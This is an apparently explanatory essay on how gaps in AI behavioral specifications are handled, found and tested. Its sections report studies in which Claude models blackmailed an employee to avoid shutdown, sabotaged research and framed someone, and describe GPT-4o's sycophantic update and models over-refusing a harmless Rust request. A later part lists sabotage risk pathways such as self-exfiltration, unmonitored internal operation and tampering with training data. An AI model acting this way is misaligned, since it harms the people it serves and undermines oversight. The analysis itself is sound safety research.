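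Economists also warn that if an employer ties pay closely to the part of a job that is easy to measure, workers neglect the rest, as in the clinic that rewarded only hours with patients. The best contract may then offer little or no incentive for the measured part.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main point is that law and custom fill the gaps in a contract before anyone has to go to court. They return to the robot that earns a reward for moving boxes and breaks a vase on the way. A human mover paid only by the box would walk around the vase. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the mover knows that the customer would be angry, that a court would probably find an implied duty to take care, and that other people would think badly of anyone who ignored that duty. A robot with the same contract can't draw on these unwritten terms unless someone builds in that ability. They therefore propose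 research on AI systems that can predict what a community would read into an incomplete instruction.

Language models have made that proposal look more practical than it did in 2019, since they are trained on a great deal of text about movers, vases and courts. The comparison with contracts still fails in several ways, most importantly in timing. When two companies disagree about a gap in a contract, a judge can hear both sides and award damages. No court fills the gap while a model is acting, so an agent that finds the backups has to decide for itself whether to delete them, and if it does, a later ruling can't restore the data.

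Damages would not influence the agent as they influence a mover, either. It has no money to lose, and whether it cares about anyone's disapproval depends on its training. Its errors can also do more harm than a careless mover's, because a model that treats whatever its specification leaves out as permitted may do so for thousands of companies in the same week.

Software can restore some of what the courts provide. For example, a cloud provider might keep deleted files for 30 days, so that the company could object and someone could decide what the instruction had meant before the files were erased.

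### OpenAI's Model Spec

Companies know that their behavioral specifications have gaps, and some include instructions for interpreting those gaps. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave every instruction a level of authority. "Root" rules come first, and nobody can override them. Next come OpenAI's system-level rules, then developers' instructions, then users' instructions, and finally guidelines, which context is enough to override. The lower levels govern whatever the root rules leave open.

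OpenAI did not choose one rule for all gaps. It used all four, depending on what was missing.

| Gap | What the model should do | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rule requires the model to refuse a request | Help | Permissive |
| An action lies outside the scope agreed with the user | Don't take it, even if it seems best for the user; report this and seek approval | Restrictive, then ask |
| The user may have left out a "not" | Check before doing anything costly | Ask |
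| A user pastes in an error message and writes nothing else | Work out what the user wants, probably an explanation | Infer |
| Two root rules conflict | Do nothing | Restrictive |

The pattern is roughly that the model should be generous with information and careful with actions. In one example from the document, which is close to the backup case, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI's preferred response is to show the user a list first and suggest archiving the emails instead. This response is cautious even though the user explicitly asked for deletion and left no gap to fill. By the same reasoning, an agent that finds backups nobody has mentioned should certainly not delete them without asking.

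OpenAI also warned against asking too often, because users who must confirm trivial steps get used to confirming everything. The model should therefore assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, and skip unnecessary questions. That assumption works well for error messages but less well for old backups, which reasonable companies handle differently.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired much of its detailed style guidance and added guidance on using context. One of the values, care, includes following relevant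 social and professional norms. Courts have long filled gaps in contracts with the customs of the trade. The customs of system administrators would protect the backups, since few administrators would erase them without checking.

Inference now has a larger role, but OpenAI has also set limits on it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as writing that a model which follows instructions only literally fails "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". OpenAI added that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. The model may predict what a user would decide after thinking it over, and may raise points the user has overlooked, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision the user has made. Under this principle, an agent that is 95% sure the company would approve deleting the backups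 still doesn't have approval.

OpenAI applies the same approach to developers' instructions and to the Spec itself. So if the Spec doesn't cover a case, the model should consider what OpenAI would have wanted, without deciding on OpenAI's behalf.

OpenAI kept an earlier root-level rule that the model should treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. The agent can't reason that the account is probably a simulation and the backups are probably fake. But OpenAI moved the general principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted this change, though he reports an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. If a company has given no instructions about side effects, the agent should still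 be cautious by default.

He also criticized the new examples. In many of them, several considerations already settle the answer, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. An example about an agent wiping a live customer database would have the same weakness, because every plausible reading of the specification forbids it. The case of the old backups is more informative because sensible readings lead to different answers.

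### Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft's draft code

Anthropic relies on inference more openly. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the company acknowledged leaving many questions unanswered. Where the document needs interpreting, Claude should choose the reading that makes it most coherent, drawing on the text, Anthropic's explanations and the company's broader intentions. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave judges similar advice, and *Riggs v. Palmer* was one of his favorite examples.

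The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, which Anthropic calls hard constraints, on extreme actions such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic added that these are not the only things Claude should never do, so an action isn't acceptable just because it isn't on the list. The Ninth Amendment similarly prevents people from using the list of rights in the US Constitution to deny that others exist.

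When Claude works as an agent, Anthropic asked it to avoid needless delays by finding ways to ask questions without stopping work, or by making choices that are easy to reverse. It advised special caution before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile. In the backup case, Claude might send a question about the backups and look for other savings while it waits.

When Claude can't finish a task within its limits, Anthropic also asked it to be especially careful about concluding that a safeguard or boundary doesn't apply to its case, and to report that the task is impossible as specified rather than subvert a safeguard. The backup agent, stuck at 14%, would be tempted to decide that a rule protecting "company records" doesn't cover old backups.

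Microsoft put a similar idea near the center of its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*) and opened a consultation on it (Daws, 2026, *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct*).

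This priority determines what a model should do when a rule blocks its goal. If the company had forbidden the agent to touch backups, the agent would have to report a saving of 14% and stop. But the priority doesn't determine whether a rule covers the backups. If no rule mentions them, an agent that deletes them has not worked around a rule, at least on a literal reading. The priority may still help indirectly, because an agent has less to gain by reading the rules narrowly if missing the target is acceptable.

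### Detailed rules or judgment

Companies can respond to gaps by writing more rules or by relying more on the model's judgment. In 2025, OpenAI defended detailed defaults by arguing that a model could in theory derive many answers from general principles, but that doing so every time would be impractical and would make its behavior harder to predict. If a company's agents have a rule against deleting backups without approval, the company can plan around that rule and check afterwards whether they followed it. Clear rules are also harder to argue with. *AI Needs a Ten Commandments*, an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, warns that rules that aren't perfectly clear "risk becoming negotiable".

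Adding a rule can make the remaining gaps more misleading. Suppose the company, after a scare, tells its agent never to delete backups less than a year old. Without the rule, a careful agent would have asked before deleting three-year-old ones. Now it can infer that the company considered backups and deliberately protected only the recent ones, so the older ones are less safe than before. The company could add that its list is incomplete, but the agent would then need judgment for everything else.

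Adding detail can also make a specification less clear. The Council on Foreign Relations essay objects to long documents because people have trouble spotting violations of them. A list of ten commandments would be easier to check, but it would omit far more than a 37-page document does.

The argument for judgment is that no author can list every kind of file an agent might find, but a capable model already knows what backups are for, that some companies must keep records for years, and that cheaper storage exists. A model that uses this knowledge can handle cases its authors never considered. Anthropic made this argument in its constitution, while granting that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate. It also worried that training a model to follow narrow rules could generalize into unwanted habits.

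But nobody can inspect a judgment before the model makes it. If an agent wrongly infers that the company has abandoned its backups, deleting them looks like a sensible saving until somebody needs the data. A company also can't rely on judgment if different models, or the same model on different days, fill the same gap differently. Better inference may not remove the danger either. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz doubted that doing what people mean would ultimately be enough, and pointed to Isaac Asimov's fiction. In Asimov's later novels, robots reason from a law against harming individual people to an unwritten law about protecting humanity, and then steer history in secret. The purpose they infer behind their instructions allows them to do things that nobody authorized.

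This objection is weaker when a mistake is easy to undo. That suggests leaving reversible choices to the model and requiring explicit approval for permanent ones, which would settle the backup case without a rule about backups. The agent could move the files to cheaper storage but could not delete them without approval. But some archives take hours to return a file, so if the company's main system failed that night, the agent might not be able to reverse the move in time.

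## How can silence in a specification be found and tested?

In the backup example, the company discovers the gap in its rules only when its agent runs into it. If the rules are few and precise, someone can find such gaps in advance by listing every combination of conditions and checking what the rules require in each one.

Suppose a company gives its storage agent two rules: delete a file if its owner asks, and never delete a backup less than a year old. The rules depend on three yes-or-no conditions (whether the owner asked, whether the file is a backup, and whether it is less than a year old), so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases. Software developers call a list of such cases a *decision table*.

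| Is it a backup? | Is it at least a year old? | Did the owner ask? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Delete |
| Yes | Yes | No | No rule applies |
| Yes | No | Yes | The rules conflict |
| Yes | No | No | Keep |
| No | Yes | Yes | Delete |
| No | Yes | No | No rule applies |
| No | No | Yes | Delete |
| No | No | No | No rule applies |

The two rules settle four cases, conflict in one and leave three open, including the old backups that nobody asked the agent to delete. The company can now decide those cases before the agent starts work.

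Wayne's *Modeling Missing Requirements* uses tables to look for gaps in the rules of a small programming exercise about the stock of a fantasy inn. Most items lose quality every day, and lose it twice as fast after their sell-by date, but aged brie gains quality as it gets older. The rules don't specify what happens to brie after its sell-by date. Its quality could keep rising by 1 point a day, rise by 2, fall by 2 or stay the same. The exercise then adds a rule that magically conjured items lose quality twice as fast as normal ones. If any item can be conjured, this rule raises the number of unspecified rows in the tables from one to seven. One of the new rows covers an ordinary case, a conjured item past its sell-by date. Wayne thought it most reasonable for such an item to lose quality four times as fast, but knew of a client who had wanted three times.

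Each added yes-or-no condition doubles the size of the table, so 10 conditions need 1,024 rows and 30 need more than a billion. Wayne also points out that 3 conditions make 16 cases instead of 8 if the order in which they apply matters. With 10 conditions, there are nearly 10 million ordered cases. Order matters for an agent that might ask permission either before or after it deletes something.

Enumeration can find overlooked combinations of the conditions in the table, but it can't find conditions that were left out. If a court has ordered the company to keep all its records, the table above won't show that the agent needs a rule about it, because no column mentions court orders. A faster computer would help with a larger table, but not with choosing the columns. The exercise also has a fixed list of item types, whereas people can ask an AI model about anything. Finally, the table requires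 a clear answer for every condition, although people might disagree about whether a copy that an employee made before editing a file is a backup.

### Sampling hard choices

Researchers who can't list every case can test a sample. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. The list came from an analysis of 700,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026).

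These values form about 5.5 million pairs, and the researchers drew 150,000 of them at random. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that brings the two values into conflict, then two variants in which the user clearly favors one of the values. In one request, a user who has to address the board in half an hour wants a paragraph with no caveats promising that a move to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had over 410,000 requests, about 300,000 of which differed enough from one another for the main analysis.

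Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. To compare the answers, the researchers had Claude 4 Opus describe seven ways of responding to each request, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favoring it (6), and then had a model match each answer to the closest description. They calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each of the two values and used the larger as the disagreement score. If six models score 5 and six score 2, the disagreement is 1.5, which was the threshold for high disagreement. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

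Disagreement could simply reflect differences between companies, so Zhang and colleagues checked the five OpenAI models against the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Three models judged each answer against the Spec, and an answer failed if at least two of them found it non-compliant or could not determine whether it complied.

| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | All five answers pass | All five answers fail |
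|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The researchers grouped scenarios by how much the OpenAI models disagreed. All five models failed in 0.7% of scenarios in the lowest-disagreement group and 9.7% in the highest-disagreement group.

The researchers treat these total failures as a sign of a problem in the specification. If the rules clearly permit some response, at least one of five models that respond in very different ways should find it. That inference is reasonable, but a hard request can cause both disagreement and failure even if the specification is clear. Even in the highest group, at least one answer passed in about nine out of ten scenarios. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so none of these rates describes ordinary use.

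### Gaps, contradictions and vague wording

Researchers can use the scores to decide where to look, but they still have to read the cases to see what went wrong. In one case, a user wanted information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses. Refusing broke the principle of assuming good intentions, while helping broke the safety principles. Zhang and colleagues trace this conflict to a gap in the Spec, whose section on restricted content didn't list the risk. If OpenAI had listed it, the model would have had a clear instruction to refuse. The same case can therefore count as a contradiction or a gap, depending on how one would fix it.

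Vague wording causes a different problem from silence. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another stressed the market. Both answers failed because the Spec requires an objective point of view, but the Spec doesn't settle what an objective answer would be.

The judges had trouble with the wording too, and each pair agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, two judges disagreed about whether an omission amounts to a claim. A parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 passed the resulting curriculum because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate.

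Sometimes very different answers all pass. When a user asked how to build self-defense weapons, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Spec lacks the detail needed to distinguish better answers from worse ones. But OpenAI may have meant to leave that choice to the model, in which case passing every answer was correct. We can't tell from the scores whether the omission was deliberate.

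This method has the most trouble detecting complete silence, because a model can hardly violate a specification that doesn't mention the subject. The judges looked for broken principles, so an answer about something the Spec never mentions will usually pass. In effect, the check treats whatever the Spec leaves out as permitted. Judges might find these gaps more reliably if they had to quote the passage that settles each case and report when there isn't one.

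Some disagreements had causes outside the specification. Larger models refused a harmless request for code in the programming language Rust, apparently because the code used a feature called "unsafe", while smaller models supplied it. Claude 4 Opus refused to provide a study plan for synthetic biology because Anthropic had added a separate safety filter to that model. Cases of high disagreement therefore include gaps, contradictions, vague wording and ordinary mistakes by models.

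### When the models agree

All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, seemingly because of the Spec's principles about accuracy. But the Spec also instructed models to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion, and one of its examples had the model write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. By that standard, all five models broke their specification in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found this only because they checked compliance as well as looking for disagreement between models.

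Agreement also doesn't show that a specification is complete, because models learn from much the same text and may share habits that no specification mentions. If all twelve models moved the company's old backups to cheaper storage, they would agree perfectly even though the specification had no rule about old backups. The company would be relying on a habit, which can change when a developer updates the model.

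### Requirements that prompts leave out

A more direct test is to remove a requirement from the instructions and see whether the model still meets it, much as interpretability researchers ablate a component. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this with prompts, the written instructions that developers give a model when they build a product on it. They collected 60 requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. One travel requirement was to warn users about the weather. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task, and the researchers rotated them so that each requirement appeared equally often. Automatic checks, which agreed with human graders 95.6% of the time, measured how often each model met each requirement.

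Models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of the combinations of requirement, model and prompt. On average, leaving a requirement unstated lowered accuracy by 22.6%, and the largest drop was 93.1%.

Models met the 98% standard in 70.7% of cases where the unstated requirement was about format, such as starting with a summary, but in only 22.9% of cases where it applied only under certain conditions, like the weather warning. This is unfortunate, since developers easily overlook conditional requirements too. When the requirements came from developers' existing prompts, models met the standard without being told in 65.2% of cases, so developers often seem to write down what the model would have done anyway.

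Success on unstated requirements also varied from prompt to prompt more than twice as much as success on stated ones. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for product descriptions that readers could skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to write them than the May version. A developer who had checked this in May would have had no reason to add an instruction, and might have learned of the change from customers.

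Stating every requirement isn't a good solution either. Models met 98.7% of requirements when a prompt stated only one, but with 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o averaged 85.0% and the smaller Llama 3.3 averaged 79.7%. Yang and colleagues therefore used a search procedure to choose which requirements to state and which to leave out. This improved accuracy by 3.8% and made prompts more than 40% shorter. Leaving a requirement out relies on the model meeting it unprompted, so they recommend testing every known requirement, stated or not, whenever the model or prompt changes.

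All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may handle long lists better. The experiment also started from a list of 60 known requirements, so it measures what happens when a developer leaves one of them out, but can't reveal a requirement that nobody has thought of.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Models can also stop meeting a requirement their developer has stated. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy, but the tests OpenAI ran before the launch did not adequately check for it.

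In a post on May 2, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI were already researching it. The company weighed the good results against the testers' unease and released the update, then began to withdraw it three days later.

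OpenAI counted the absence of failed tests as a pass. But when a report lists only failures, readers can't tell a quality that passed from one that nobody measured. The user trial may even have been misleading, since people often enjoy flattery.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, which fixes this one omission. It also said that concerns about a model's behavior could now block a launch even if they were based on testers' impressions and the metrics were good. The second change is broader because it also covers problems for which OpenAI has no test.

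### From stated principles to unstated cases

Tests and rules cover only some situations, so developers hope that a model trained on principles will apply them to the rest. But examples alone don't determine which principle a model learns. If an agent learns from examples in which it asks before deleting backups, the lesson could be about backups, deletion or anything that can't be undone. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification before training them on examples of good behavior. Two models given the same training on examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed.

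Anthropic has tested how far principles carry over to dilemmas that its constitution for Claude doesn't directly mention. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes tried to blackmail him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mostly to a gap in the models' safety training, nearly all of which was ordinary chat without the tools that an agent uses. They think that in a situation this training didn't cover, the model took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model evidently falls back on a default when its training leaves out a case too, and here that default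 came partly from science fiction.

The researchers then gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of doing the right thing in dilemmas like those in the tests | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also reasons about its ethics | About 3% |
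| Examples of advising users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final revision to fit the constitution | 19% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action in situations close to those in the tests helped only a little. Training on advice worked much better, although the advice involved no tools and the user was the one facing the dilemma. The researchers needed 28 times as much text to reach a similar rate when they used dilemmas like those in the tests. Most of the benefit of the advice disappeared when they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match the relevant part of the constitution, so the content of the advice was crucial.

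Training on dilemmas like those in the tests also didn't reduce misbehavior in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved, just as OpenAI's launch tests had made the GPT-4o update look ready.

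In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the model learned something more general from them, but a model that still blackmails in about one test out of five has not absorbed the principle. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their audits cover a finite set of failures and can't rule out harmful behavior elsewhere.

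Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, was less hopeful. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carry over much better than others on a few tests of older models, while Lindsey was describing the company's wider experience. He also reports that newer Claude models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. That will probably make it harder to tell from a model's written work whether it has learned a principle or only the expected answers.

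Training has generalized well in some cases where the failure was already easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced these failures on a test that the agents hadn't optimized for, in longer audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents improved their methods by trying to raise scores on existing safety benchmarks, which wouldn't exist for a failure that nobody has noticed yet.

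## What does a threat model say about the threats it does not list?

Safety assessors can't test for a failure nobody has noticed, yet they have to judge whether a whole system is safe. They usually list *risk pathways*, which are described routes by which the system could cause harm, and judge each one. The total is then

total risk = risk from the listed pathways + remainder

The *remainder* is the risk from every pathway the threat model does not list. An assessor who reports the risk from the listed pathways as the total risk treats the remainder as zero.

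Suppose an assessor lists eight pathways and gives each a 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the pathways are independent, their combined risk is about 0.4%. If she then concludes that the total risk is under 1%, she is also claiming that the risk from pathways she didn't list is under about 0.6%. That limit is higher than the combined risk of the eight she listed, and her analysis of those eight doesn't show whether the unlisted risk falls below it.

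The remainder matters more as safeguards improve. In this table, the developer keeps reducing the listed risks, while the remainder stays at 0.5%.

| Risk per listed pathway | All eight | Total with the remainder | Share of the total from the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 56% |
| 0.025% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 71% |
| 0.005% | 0.04% | 0.54% | 93% |

A tenfold improvement on every listed pathway reduces the total by only 40%, but someone who looked at just the second column would think the system had become ten times safer.

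Editing the list changes the reported total but not the actual risk. If the assessor had started with nine pathways at 0.05% each and deleted one, the total would fall from 0.45% to 0.4%, and the risk from unlisted pathways would grow by 0.05 percentage points. An honest assessor who lists many pathways can therefore report a higher total than a careless one who lists few.

### Completeness uncertainty

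Nuclear engineers call this problem *completeness uncertainty*. In a *probabilistic risk assessment*, or PRA, they trace the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor and add up how often each should happen. Draft guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, divides the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. An engineer who doesn't know a pump's exact failure rate has parameter uncertainty, and one who doesn't know how best to represent an operator's response to an alarm has model uncertainty. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the assessment leaves out, both phenomena nobody has recognized and known factors that have no agreed method of analysis.

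A known omission is easier to handle than an unknown one. The final guidance, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), ties the treatment of uncertainty to the decision being made. Suppose a nuclear plant wants permission to keep a pump out of service for longer repairs, but its probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) leaves out earthquakes. The engineers can add earthquakes to the PRA, use a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that earthquakes could not change the decision, or narrow the request so that earthquakes don't affect it.

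No calculation can bound the risk from a phenomenon nobody has recognized. The NRC's draft discusses such phenomena in its advice on making decisions after the PRA is complete. Regulators also require safety margins and several layers of protection, and they monitor how plants perform. A containment building, for example, can hold back radioactive material whichever sequence of failures released it, so it reduces the risk even from failures nobody has listed.

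Nuclear engineers also have thousands of reactor-years of operating experience, so they can check whether real incidents followed the sequences on their lists. AI developers replace their most capable models every few months, which leaves them much less time to find out which threats they missed.

### From nine pathways to eight

Anthropic began publishing assessments of this kind in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented the first one as practice for reports that company policy might later require. The assessment covered the risk that Claude Opus 4's own misaligned actions could contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The full report (Anthropic, 2025) rated this risk as very low but not completely negligible. It gave no figure because its authors did not think they understood the pathways well enough to agree on one.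 With only verbal ratings, readers can't tell whether several "very low" risks add up to a very low total.

The pilot listed nine pathways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) listed eight for the newer Claude Opus 4.6. Both reports rated how often a model would have to misbehave for a pathway to lead to catastrophe, and how difficult the hardest step would be. The ratings below are the pilot's.

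| Pathway | Frequency needed | Difficulty | In the February list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing consistently poor work on safety research | High | Low | Yes |
| Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Low | High | Yes |
| Leaving weaknesses in code for later models to use | Low | High | Yes |
| Tampering with later models' training data | Moderate | Moderate | Yes |
| Leaking information that harms the developer | Low | Low | No |
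| Copying itself to outside computers and operating there | Low | High | Yes |
| Running inside the company without oversight | Moderate | High | Yes |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Yes |
| Influencing major governments' decisions | High | Moderate | Yes |

The missing pathway is leaks. In the pilot, Anthropic had called it the least well mitigated of the nine and the most likely to lead to a significant incident, though it contributed much less to the risk of catastrophe than the more direct pathways. The February report doesn't explain the removal where it describes its pathways. The pilot suggests two possible reasons: leaks were the pathway furthest from direct catastrophe, and they raised the risk only on the assumption that Anthropic's success makes the world safer. Either might justify the change, but readers of the February list can't tell whether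 the danger had shrunk, moved to another category or fallen out of scope.

Removing leaks also made the rest of the list easier to defend. Much of Anthropic's reassurance came from general evidence that its models were unreliable at complex tasks and showed no consistent dangerous goals. A complicated plan gives an unreliable model many chances to fail noticeably, and a plan that requires repeated misbehavior would probably reveal a consistent goal. A leak doesn't require a complicated plan or repeated misbehavior. It was the only pathway that the pilot rated low on both frequency and difficulty, so it needed its own evidence.

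Anthropic did collect some evidence. It placed Claude Opus 4 in 11 fictional scenarios in which the model, working as a coding agent, found documents that seemed to expose severe wrongdoing at an AI developer. The model leaked nothing in ten runs of each scenario. If we treat these as 110 independent trials, the result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with leaks in up to about 2.7% of such situations. This is useful evidence about an extreme case, but readers of the February report could not see how the newer model compared, because the report no longer included the pathway.

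Both reports acknowledged that misaligned models could cause a catastrophe in many ways they did not list, and neither treated the risk from those as zero. The pilot report said that its evidence largely addressed "any sabotage-related pathway that poses severe risks". The February report made the weaker claim that the listed pathways, together with others that involve similar risk factors and call for similar safeguards, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk".

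How reassuring that is depends on whether one measures the risk before or after the safeguards. Suppose the risk without safeguards would be 10%, and the listed and similar pathways account for 95% of it, or 9.5 percentage points. If the safeguards remove 99% of that part, 0.095 points remain. The safeguards don't address the other pathways, so their 0.5 points remain too. The total risk is then 0.595%, and 84% of it comes from pathways outside the "vast majority".

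The pilot also named 13 claims that its conclusion relied on, with examples of events that would undermine each one. The examples include a large jump in capability and a government's heavy reliance on Claude, but not the discovery of an important pathway that the pilot had left out. Even the example about a model doing something unexpected applies only if the action could raise the risk from "one of the pathways discussed here".

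### The argument of Claim 7

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave the remainder a place in the equation. The report covered the company's models as of July 15, chiefly Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. It divided the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment into three parts:

total = covered pathways + uncovered pathways + engineered misalignment

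Harm from misalignment that nobody intended is covered if it passes through one of the eight pathways and uncovered if it comes about any other way. The last part contains cases where a person or an AI deliberately made a model misaligned, for example by tampering with its training data.

Anthropic analyzed its listed threats in detail. It separated misalignment it already knew about from misalignment it might have missed, and divided the latter into a kind that appears across many situations and a kind that appears only in particular ones. It estimated the expected harm from each by multiplying the probability that such misalignment exists, the harm it would do, and the fraction of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent. Six numbered claims support these estimates. For threats it did not list, Anthropic relied on a single claim, Claim 7, headed "Threat modeling is sufficient", which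 takes up about two of the report's 186 pages. Six months earlier, Anthropic had said it was not arguing that its list was sufficient.

The argument for Claim 7 is roughly that Anthropic thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, found these eight pathways, and has a strong case that each is unlikely or that the company would notice and respond in time. Anthropic concludes from this that the risk from other pathways is low.

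The strong case against each of the eight pathways supports the estimate for the part they cover. It is evidence about uncovered pathways only if they resemble these eight. The reason to think they do is that Anthropic looked for others and found none that changed its assessment. A critic can fairly object that this amounts to having thought hard. McCarthy's puzzlers never consider the sea monster, and they would not discover it by thinking harder about bridges and leaky boats.

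A list based on careful thought is still evidence, and comparing it with a second list can help us estimate how much it misses. Suppose an outside team draws up its own list without seeing Anthropic's, finds ten pathways, and four of them are among Anthropic's eight. Anthropic has then found 40% of the outside team's pathways. If it has also found 40% of all pathways, there are about 20, and the two teams together have missed about six. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The calculation assumes that the teams think independently and that all pathways are equally easy to find. Safety researchers read much of the same work, so they probably overlook many of the same pathways, which would make the true total higher. The calculation also doesn't measure how dangerous the pathways are.

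Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the list useful and necessary but not sufficient for its role in Claim 7. He argues that solving eight problems is strong evidence about an unexpected one only if the eight work like a *held-out test set*, which machine learning developers keep aside so that good results on it can't come from preparing for its examples. If Anthropic built its safeguards with the eight pathways in mind, their success against those eight doesn't show how they would handle a ninth. A fairer test would finalize the safeguards first and then ask other people for new pathways. Even if the safeguards handled all ten of ten new pathways, they might still fail against as many as a quarter of similar ones, at the same 95% confidence level.

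Claim 7 would be stronger if it rested mainly on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. A model that can't hide a complicated plan on the list would also struggle to hide one that isn't, so nobody has to know the plan in advance. But this argument offers little protection against harm that needs no concealment, such as a single quick action or damage that looks like ordinary work.

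Anthropic's threat model concentrates on harm a model intends, but an agent pursuing some other goal can cause the same damage unintentionally, as when a robot breaks a vase while doing another task. For example, Mowshowitz argues that failures at OpenAI, which ended with a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, did mostly incidental harm, including damage to OpenAI's own training process.

The list also affects how Anthropic interprets its other evidence. As Mowshowitz reports the definitions, misalignment counts as "severe" if it could contribute to a priority pathway. Anthropic uses two of its claims about the covered part to argue that the danger from unknown severe misalignment is small. Misalignment that could cause a catastrophe only by a route not on the list would not be severe in this sense, so those claims don't apply to it, however much harm it could do. The audits behind the claims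 may well look for every kind of misbehavior, in which case they would offer some protection that the definitions don't mention. Mowshowitz worries that such definitions encourage people to treat the chosen threats as the only ones that matter.

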